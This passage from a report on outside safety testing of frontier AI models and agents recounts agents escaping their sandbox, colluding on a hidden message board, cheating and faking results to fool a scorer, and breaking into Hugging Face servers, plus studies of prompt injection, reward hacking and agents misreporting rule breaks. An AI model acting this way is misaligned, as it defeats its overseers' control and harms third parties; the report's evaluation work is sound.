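| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated |

Access to a version without refusal training matters because that version answers harmful requests that the public one would refuse. Testers can then measure what the model can do, and so what an attacker might get from it after defeating the safeguards.

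OpenAI's testing was the broadest. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, looked for scheming and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. SecureBio tested biological capabilities, and Irregular and UK AISI tested cyberattack skills. US CAISI, the American government's counterpart to UK AISI, tested both. OpenAI also gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of how its monitoring system works. OpenAI capped how many queries most testers could send.

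Outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 before its public release but after OpenAI's staff had begun using it widely, which was too late to protect the company itself from a dangerous model. Meta said that its outside tests of Muse Spark were complete before broad internal use. In its summary of findings, the institute credits only OpenAI with disclosing this timing, but its grading sheet also includes Meta's answer.

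Outside testing of Meta's Muse Spark was probably less extensive than the company's list of eight organisations suggests. Scale AI tested whether the model resists harmful requests, Handshake AI tried to break its safeguards, Apollo Research examined it for deception and loss of control, and Irregular tested its cyber capabilities. The other four helped Meta model biosecurity threats, design and run experiments, and interpret the results, and much of that work is closer to consultancy than to independent testing.

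Anthropic named only one outside tester, UK AISI, which evaluated the model's cyber capabilities and checked for possible signs of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One reviewer complained of a "minimal external footprint". A single model's entry can give a misleading picture of a developer's overall practice, though, as Anthropic worked with METR on the later Claude Opus 5.5.

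Six months earlier, in its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute had recorded outside testing at five of eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. Meta reported none for Llama 4. By the summer, Meta had begun to report outside testing, while xAI and Z.ai had stopped doing so.

xAI may have changed only what it discloses. Its earlier entry came from its answers to the institute's survey, in which it said that unnamed evaluators had tested Grok 4, at least one of them for more than five weeks. It didn't return the 2026 survey. Z.ai did return it, and said that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. For the earlier GLM-4.6 it had reported tests of "general safety issues" by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

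Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies confirmed to have had no outside testing. The other four without named testers are the four that didn't answer the survey, so, as with the blanks in the AI Agent Index, it is unclear whether they had no outside testing or just didn't report it.

Google DeepMind has become more open about who tests its models, but the maximum access it reports giving them has become shorter. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it withheld the testers' names and gave at least one of them between three and five weeks of access. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it named three firms, and no tester had access for more than three weeks.

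### What remains rare even among the leaders

The institute's staff wrote "Not Mentioned" under independent review of safety evaluations for all nine models. They were looking for outside experts commissioned by the company to check the accuracy of its internal tests and its reading of the results. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by promising, in its framework, outside review of its risk reports. METR has already reviewed the one on sabotage.

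Most frameworks leave outside testing to the company's discretion. OpenAI says it will work with third parties if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates these documents in detail, gave OpenAI 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations, because the company makes no firm commitment to this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), many other developers also say they use outside evaluators where appropriate, but most evaluators have had no access to the live systems that developers use internally. Without that access, evaluators can learn a good deal about a model but little about whether the company's own controls work.

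Bug bounties are more common than commissioned tests, but their scope varies. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably defeats its safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first technique to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. Google also accepts reports about its AI's behaviour. xAI's bounty covers ordinary security flaws but excludes model behaviour and AI safety. The institute credits Meta with covering catastrophic risks in its summary, but its grading sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security problems. The staff found no public bounty at the other four companies.

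### How much published testing outsiders do

A broader 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, looked at individual tests instead of companies. It listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and identified the organisation that ran each one and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 by others, or a little over two per system card, compared with almost five internal ones.

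These averages don't show how many of the 75 cards cite any outside test, and a few companies with many outside partners could account for most of the 166. The total also doesn't reflect depth, since a quick automated test and a three-week investigation each count as one evaluation. Companies that publish no system cards aren't in the data, so the internal share describes only relatively open developers.

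The study also found that the same outside evaluators recur across developers, and the AI Safety Index shows the same pattern. The four companies with outside testing named twelve organisations, not counting METR, whose work OpenAI listed but which didn't test GPT-5.5 directly. Apollo Research worked with three of the companies, and UK AISI, SecureBio and Irregular each worked with two. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe a small group of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies working with the few developers that volunteer. Using the same testers makes results easier to compare, but a blind spot in one organisation's methods could affect several companies.

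Outside evaluators also get their funding from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the researchers found it more concentrated than chance would produce. Some evaluators receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. The researchers could trace only disclosed funding, so they may have missed other financial ties, or funders who would make the field look less concentrated.

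OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It listed only US CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind said that it also pays its testers and has measures to keep payment separate from their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta gave the institute no details of financial ties. Payment doesn't show that a tester went easy on a company, but because there are few outside testers and some depend on developers for income, the 32% of evaluations that weren't internal shouldn't all count as fully independent.

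### What system cards leave out

System cards are the main evidence for all of these counts, and even the most detailed ones omit information that readers need to interpret the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological risks. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately before all three settled disagreements. They sent their draft assessments to the companies for comment.

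Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by a test in at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No single report came close to meeting 16. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for the best in the o3 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. No company gave an example question, fully described how it drew out the model's abilities, or said what results would have changed its conclusion.

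Two of the omissions made the models' abilities harder to judge. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not whether the model had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison is rough.)

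In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a version with a single right answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the models had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably missed a real gain in a dangerous skill. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after the o3 report, but it could have explained how its choice of format might affect the result.

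Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues picked companies that were already among the most open. Their findings may also be out of date, since they thought reporting was becoming more detailed. The 2026 grading sheets partly support this. OpenAI reported expert baselines for several of GPT-5.5's biology tests, and cited thresholds set in advance when explaining why the model fell below the "Critical" level. Meta published a long safety report for Muse Spark that covered its testing methods. But the institute's staff didn't apply the STREAM checklist, so we can't tell from their sheets how many of the seven gaps have closed.

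Some developers' testing and reporting practices are still weak. Google DeepMind refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details of its tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI assigned no risk level to Grok 4.1 and reported no tests of whether it could automate AI research. The institute's staff found no dangerous-capability tests in the documentation for the DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral models. Z.ai did publish GLM-5's score on a test of how well it finds software vulnerabilities, but presented it as an achievement, not as part of a risk assessment.

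Developers also tend to neglect non-catastrophic harms in their system cards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from outsiders, looking for evaluations of bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs. Developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining in some areas, including environmental impact.

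## Does testing the underlying model cover the agent built on it?

Testing the underlying model covers only part of how an agent behaves, but many agent developers point to the safety work of the company that supplies their model. Leon Staufer, who led the 2025 agent index, said in the University of Cambridge press release that these developers "tick the AI safety box" while disclosing little about the agent itself.

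In several experiments from 2026, the same model was much less safe in one scaffold (which researchers often call a "harness") than in another, or than on its own. Other scaffolds had little effect on safety, and some made the model safer. A developer can't tell from a supplier's tests which of these applies to its own product.

### Who controls what

With HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, OpenAI makes the model, HubSpot builds the platform, a business sets up an agent on it, and the business's staff or customers use the agent.

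OpenAI controls the model's training and any filters on its own service, but it can't see what an action will change in some company's database. It can test the model alone or in a scaffold of its choice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outsiders who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. That is more realistic than testing a bare model, but Codex is a different agent from Breeze.

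HubSpot controls the agent's instructions, tools and default approval rules. It can't inspect the model's training, and it may see only part of what its customers do with their agents. It could test some typical agents in their default settings and in the riskiest settings it allows, and repeat the tests whenever OpenAI changes the model.

The business decides which records the agent can change, what triggers it and whether a person approves its actions. The business knows what damage a mistake would do, but it can't see how the model works and sees little of the platform. It could test the agent on a copy of its records and include some hostile messages, though many small businesses probably have no employee who knows how to do this.

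End users control only their own requests and, in some products, an approval button. They can report failures but can hardly test for them, partly because they often can't see what the agent did. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in the index provide a detailed record of their actions and 6 provide a summary. For 21, they found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

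The chain is shorter for some products. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. But every developer has limited control over outside tools, and 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to such tools. A customer may therefore connect a tool that neither the model maker nor the scaffold builder has examined. Staufer and colleagues warn that under this arrangement no single company is clearly responsible for the agent's safety.

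### Why behaviour changes between model and agent

An agent can refuse a request in words and still carry it out with its tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what five models said in chat with what they did when they had tools. The models often took actions that they had refused in chat, in some cases for up to 66% of the refused requests. In four of the five, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker while the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the models, so the weaker signal can't be the only cause.

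The same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent can access. Resetting a database is routine on a programmer's test copy but catastrophic on the live system. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects. Some tasks involved no attacker, only a reasonable request that the agent could carry out carefully or recklessly. Even the best model had a harmful violation rate above 54%. On six of eight older safety tests, which mostly use explicitly harmful requests or planted instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 1.2% or less. All the SABER tasks contained hazards by design, so the 54% figure doesn't show how often agents do harm in ordinary use, but it does suggest that refusing harmful requests and working carefully are different skills.

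**Memory.** An agent that keeps notes or settings between sessions can also keep hostile instructions. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in a simulated environment. The attack left lasting traces in 4% to 24% of runs, depending on the model and the scaffold.

During a long task, a model may refuse a request at one step and comply several steps later. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often an initial refusal later gave way to an unsafe action. The rate was at most 10% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that violations accumulate as tasks get longer. An agent can open files without permission and still reach the right answer, so a tester who reads only the answer will miss the violation.

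Agents read text that their users didn't write, and attackers can hide instructions in it. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid hostile instructions in web pages, in emails from trusted senders and in the files that teach an agent new skills. A test in a chat window would include none of these. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced the extra vulnerability of web agents to three features of the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the web. It puts the user's goal in the system prompt, has the model act over many steps, and lets it observe web pages as it works.

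### The same model in different scaffolds

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, on their own and inside five scaffolds for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted a failure if the model gave harmful help at least once. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of plainly worded requests on its own. Inside the five scaffolds, it failed on 2%, 4%, 20%, 24% and 72% of the same requests.

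GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, did no worse in any scaffold than it did alone on plain requests. Lee and colleagues then used an automated attack that rewords a request in response to the model's previous answers. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-6-Luna alone, and on 8% to 30% when the model was in a scaffold. For GPT-5.5, the figure rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Another AI model judged the answers, and the researchers left expert checks of the harmful answers' accuracy to future work. The model being tested was the same throughout, so the large differences must come from the scaffolds, but the researchers don't know which parts caused them.

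Bai and colleagues compared general-purpose agents by running 128 tasks, three times each, in three publicly available scaffolds. Each task combined an ordinary request with a hostile instruction in material the agent had to handle. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, for the four models they tested in all three scaffolds.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
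| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded over four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. The model completed nearly as many ordinary tasks in Nanobot (93%) as in OpenClaw (95%), so it wasn't safer there just because it did less. The safest of these models was MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 in Nanobot. The model still matters, since Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate in every scaffold, though only narrowly in Hermes. Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and its verdicts matched those from fixed rules in 90% of a sample. Errors of that size probably can't explain GLM-5.2's 42-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot.

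*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence that scaffolds don't matter much. Gringras scored 60,112 answers from six models, tested directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. It often dropped the options from multiple-choice questions, so the changed questions may explain part of the drop. Overall, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test.

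Small averages can hide large effects on individual models. In the question-splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A developer with one model and one scaffold needs to know the result for that pair. Gringras also tested only question answering, on subjects such as bias and truthfulness, so his averages are weak evidence about agents that take actions.

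*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports that the SABER researchers found a similar result for agents that do act, with nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three coding frameworks. This suggests that test results from one realistic coding scaffold may carry over to others. It doesn't show that chat tests are enough, since even the best model did badly on SABER.

A scaffold can also make a model safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gave agents an explicit step for reasoning about safety and the option to refuse. With these additions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing over 90%, and still completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones, respectively. The supplier's system card may therefore understate how safe a careful developer's agent is, but the developer has to test the agent to show this.

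### The case for relying on the supplier's tests

Staufer and colleagues accept that the agents' dependence on three main suppliers could simplify evaluation, because testers can concentrate on a few models. The suppliers also have deeper access to the models and more specialists than a small agent developer. It would be wasteful for every maker of a scheduling assistant to repeat OpenAI's biology tests. But a flaw in one model update could spread to hundreds of agents, so developers have a reason to retest their products after each update.

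Another argument is that many enterprise agents, like Breeze, have limited reach. Huyut, who works for a bank, tested this kind of agent in a simulated bank. He ran four mid-sized open models in five scaffolds on 156 cases, such as refund requests and loan cancellations, for a total of 3,120 conversations. He scored each conversation by applying fixed rules to the agent's recorded actions and messages.

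Some of his results support relying on the supplier. Averaged across the models, the agents handled 87.3% to 92.1% of cases correctly, depending on the scaffold, and one model's results varied by only 1.9 points. The agents made mistakes with date calculations in every scaffold, a weakness that a test of the bare model would probably have caught.

Another model handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the bank's rules and 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, which moved it from last to first among the four models. The evidence that scaffolds affect some models more than others fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the pattern needs confirming with more cases.

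Huyut also found that in 26% of the 287 conversations in which an agent broke a rule, it told the customer that it hadn't. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the deadline, then told a customer asking for an exception that it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed. The customer's second message was scripted and assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of these denials. Even so, a test that checked only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Restricting what an agent can do reduces the damage it can cause, but it can still make mistakes within those limits.

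Staufer and colleagues argue that agent test results depend on the tools available and the level of autonomy, so evaluators should test the tools in use as well as the conversation. The model supplier could sensibly test for dangerous knowledge and general weaknesses, while the agent developer tests refusals, permissions and resistance to hostile text.

The division isn't perfect, because a scaffold can also make a model more capable. OpenAI gives the example of a scaffold that saves its progress and retries failed steps, which may let a model finish a long task it never completes in a simpler set-up. If a developer's scaffold is better than the one the supplier used for testing, the supplier may have underestimated what the agent can do.

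### What an agent-specific evaluation contains

ChatGPT Agent, which has its own system card, works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with a browser and a command terminal whose network access is limited. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated it for:

- compliance with usage policies;
- resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards;
- hallucinations and fairness;
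- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyber capabilities and autonomy.

A card for a bare model could cover all of these subjects. An agent-specific evaluation must also show how the product behaves with its browser, terminal and approval step for purchases in place. The research above suggests that a thorough one would contain:

1. **A description of the system.** It should give the model, tools, safeguards and scaffold, and how much time or computing the tester allowed. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), researchers argue that scores from different models can't be validly compared without this information.
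2. **Forbidden actions and dummy accounts**, as in the example of the start-up's travel agent. For ChatGPT Agent, one forbidden action might be paying for something without the user's approval.
3. **Ordinary, hostile and faulty conditions.** Liu and colleagues planted hostile instructions in material that tools returned, gave agents vague goals and made tools fail.
4. **Scores based on actions.** The tester should also count harmless tasks that the agent refused, since an agent that does nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.
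5. **The same requests to the bare model**, where possible, to separate the model's weaknesses from the scaffold's. Lee and colleagues recommend this comparison.

A tester examining the approval step would check that the agent stops before every payment, including at the end of a long task and when a web page claims that the user has already agreed. The tester would rely on the record of payments, not the agent's closing message. If the agent failed, OpenAI could change the model or the scaffold, while a company that rents its model could only change the scaffold or switch suppliers.

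Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or control software change. This could be expensive. Bai and colleagues needed 5,376 runs to compare 14 combinations of model and scaffold on 128 tasks. Nine of the 30 indexed agents let customers choose between models from different suppliers, so their developers would have to test each option or tell customers which ones they haven't tested.

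## What does outside testing find, and do developers act on it?

Outside testers find problems that developers have missed or kept to themselves, but there is little public evidence that developers act on the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 179 findings of significant risk in frontier models. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers could not document a specific and proportionate response by the company. They counted a silent fix as no response, so companies may have fixed some of those 154 problems.

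The British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside testers could check a company's claims and help improve its systems, for example by telling the company which attacks got past its safeguards. The institute thought the science was too young for outsiders to certify a system as safe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

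In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or any way to communicate with one another. The agents gained both by exploiting the company's research infrastructure, then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later.

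OpenAI asked three outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

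Greenblatt (2026), summarising the *Brief independent investigation*, reports that on 8 July one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. It then set up a message board in a software cache that agents in separate sandboxes could all reach. Within four hours the agents had reconstructed how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on every task.

The agents spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate instead of simply submitting the flags. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail any agent that had clearly cheated. Some swapped their target program for one that was easier to break. Others deliberately ended their own runs to set off "tripwires", code that would send information about the scorer back to the message board. Agents faked the output of a tool in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of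 those the investigators had. All the fakes the investigators saw were crude tests that a reader would easily notice.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and later designed a malicious dataset that made the company's server share unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the method. According to the version of the report on Redwood Research's website, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

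This finding about motive is probably the investigators' most useful addition. Stronger sandboxes would make a similar escape harder, but they wouldn't change the way the agents approached the test, which gave them the reason to escape.

OpenAI already had all the transcripts, and it had disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, a few days after the investigators' first visit. The outsiders therefore didn't discover the incident, and nothing they published proves that OpenAI's staff had overlooked a particular fact. They read OpenAI's records with different questions in mind and published the answers. The two reports differ considerably:

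| | OpenAI's report | The outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | The whole incident, about two months | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Agents' written reasoning | Almost none quoted | Quoted, with analysis of motives |
| Why safeguards failed, and the planned repairs | Covered | Outside the agreed scope |

*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, criticises it for leaving out the reasoning of both the models and the employees. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew, while the outside report was far more alarming than he had expected. Without the outside report, the public would have had only OpenAI's, which covers a longer period in less depth and gives the company's own interpretation.

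### How far the investigators could see

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July (METR 2026, note to the full report). After their first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back for two days. After their second draft described gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for another two days and provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI's willingness to supply more data is a clear, if modest, example of a developer acting on outside criticism.

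Three people couldn't read so much material in that time, so they relied heavily on AI models, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was itself responsible for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident, and an unreleased model that the investigators couldn't query was responsible for most of the rest. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators' admission that they had noticed no lying by GPT-5.6 Sol but were "not confident we would have detected it".

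The model also tended to accept the agents' justifications. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous". A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation* quoted an example in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first had made too much of the incident, partly because other agents had approved the change.

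Errors of this kind would make the agents look better than they were. Such errors are less likely to affect the counts of messages and participants than the conclusions about motive, including the reassuring conclusion that the agents rarely tried to deceive people.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its report, OpenAI promised to restrict internet access, build more isolated sandboxes and spend more on monitoring models' written reasoning, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also promised to escalate alerts faster and to pause some activity when staff can't quickly explain an alert.

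These measures are specific, but it isn't possible to tell how much the outsiders contributed. OpenAI said that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis", but it had also investigated the matter itself and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. The company and the outside investigators published on the same day, and the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

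The investigators could explain much of what went wrong in one week, but they could not judge whether OpenAI's changes were good enough. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. The investigation also did not cover the earlier period, starting in May, when agents were already using unauthorised message boards, or the period after 13 July, when the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued.

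Zvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups on 16 November. The groups' first assessments will focus on models' alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. If they examine the defences that failed in July, they could provide independent evidence that those defences have been fixed, which the August investigation did not.

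### Confirming, contradicting and comparing

Most outside testing doesn't follow a crisis. In the March 2026 exercise described earlier, a METR employee attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is a better example of an outsider finding something the developer had missed than the Hugging Face case, because Anthropic presumably would have fixed weaknesses it knew about. A finding like this can also lead directly to a repair, because the company learns which part of its defences failed.

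Outsiders can also confirm what a developer believes. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 before release. One concern was that the model might be deliberately underperforming, which would make its measured abilities misleading. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, and the results helped convince METR staff that it was unlikely to be doing so. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about its testing increased their confidence.

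The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating on tasks, though the evaluation was otherwise reassuring. A count of findings can therefore be misleading, because a single report may support a developer's overall conclusion about a risk while still recording behaviour that the developer should correct.

METR has since extended this work from single models to companies' overall assessments of risk. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its first Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval.

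In that report METR mostly agreed with the companies, according to a post on Redwood Research's blog, but was less certain. They differed over how far to trust alignment assessments, which look for signs of misalignment. Anthropic, for instance, concluded that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase this risk, and called itself "moderately confident". The Redwood author thinks that developers overstate the reliability of these tests and METR relies on the same sort of claim. If so, METR's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two groups using similar methods can make the same mistake, even when one of them has no financial reason to make it.

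Developers are badly placed to compare their models with other companies', since each has the best access to its own. The security company Gray Swan runs the same tests on many developers' models and publishes the results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, a summary of a TechCrunch story, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

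The test had only 25 scenarios, so Gray Swan must have run each several times to get a figure as low as 0.8%. Twenty-five scenarios can't cover every situation in which a model might cheat, but differences this large are unlikely to result from which scenarios were chosen. The models' ranking also depended on the risk being tested. In a separate test of resistance to prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

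Gray Swan says that it funds its own public assessments and controls their conclusions. It also works for and with the companies it tests, and recently developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. It still published a very poor result for Nvidia, which is some evidence that the relationship didn't influence the scores.

A bad score on such a test gives a developer something concrete to work on, and anyone can check how its next model scores. A company might train a model to pass the test without improving its behaviour elsewhere, but the score still measures the system itself, unlike a company's announcement of a fix.

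### A release that internal tests stopped

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in the company's own tests.

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI knew of the problem before any outsider did, and it withheld the model from the public as a result. None of the outside findings described above led to anything comparable. That may be because internal testers have earlier access and report to the people who decide on releases. When an outsider finds the same flaw a few days before launch, or after it, acting on the finding is much more expensive for the company.

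The case doesn't show that outside testing is unnecessary. OpenAI made the decision about two months after the Hugging Face incident, when journalists and politicians were watching the company closely, and it might have been less cautious a year earlier. Its own staff had also failed to notice the July attack for a week. Nobody outside the company can know how many worrying internal results didn't delay a release. Outsiders hear about the tests that a company acts on or that reach a newspaper, so a few good examples are weak evidence about its usual practice.

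In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the ideal process as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the developer decides whether to release the model. Both internal and outside testers can take part. The practical question is how often outside findings lead to fixes.

### The Belfer Center's count

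Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to answer that question from public documents in a Belfer Center study published on 18 November 2026. (Casper was also first author of the first AI Agent Index.) They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

From those reports they extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, then narrowed them down:

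| Stage | Findings | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 | 18.8% |
| Findings that also met the study's significant-risk criteria | 179 | 84.8% |
| Findings with no specific and proportionate public response by the company | 154 | 86.0% |

The first step excluded about four in five findings. Many evaluation results are neutral or reassuring, such as a finding that a model can't yet do something dangerous, so a company has no reason to respond to them.

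The researchers judged hazards by frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. This makes the result harder to dismiss, because leading companies have said they take these hazards seriously. But it probably leaves out some real problems. Most frameworks don't cover bias, loss of privacy or damage to users' mental health, so the study can't show how companies respond to outside findings about these problems.

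An action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Companies met this standard for 25 of the 179 findings, or 14.0%.

The 154 other findings are therefore a mixed group. Some companies may have done nothing, while others may have made a general statement about taking safety seriously, introduced a measure too small for the problem, fixed it privately, or announced a fix without mentioning the outsiders. The study supports the conclusion that outsiders usually can't verify a company's response, but not that companies usually fail to respond.

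OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident show how hard it can be to attribute a developer's actions to an outside assessment. The changes were specific and public, and OpenAI acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed its thinking. But the company had other sources of advice and didn't link each change to a particular finding. One researcher could reasonably count the changes as an attributed response, while another who applied the rule strictly would not.

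### How much silent fixes could change the result

If companies dealt adequately with a fraction *f* of the 154 findings but made no public, attributed statement about them, the true response rate is (25 + 154*f*) / 179.

| Findings dealt with silently, of 154 | True response rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 38 (about a quarter) | 35% |
| 77 (half) | 57% |
| 115 (about three quarters) | 78% |

Companies would have responded to most of the 179 findings only if they had silently dealt with at least 65 of the 154, or 42%. This is possible, since security teams in other parts of the software industry often fix flaws without describing them in detail, to avoid helping attackers. Lawyers may also prefer that the company not confirm in writing that an outsider found its product dangerous.

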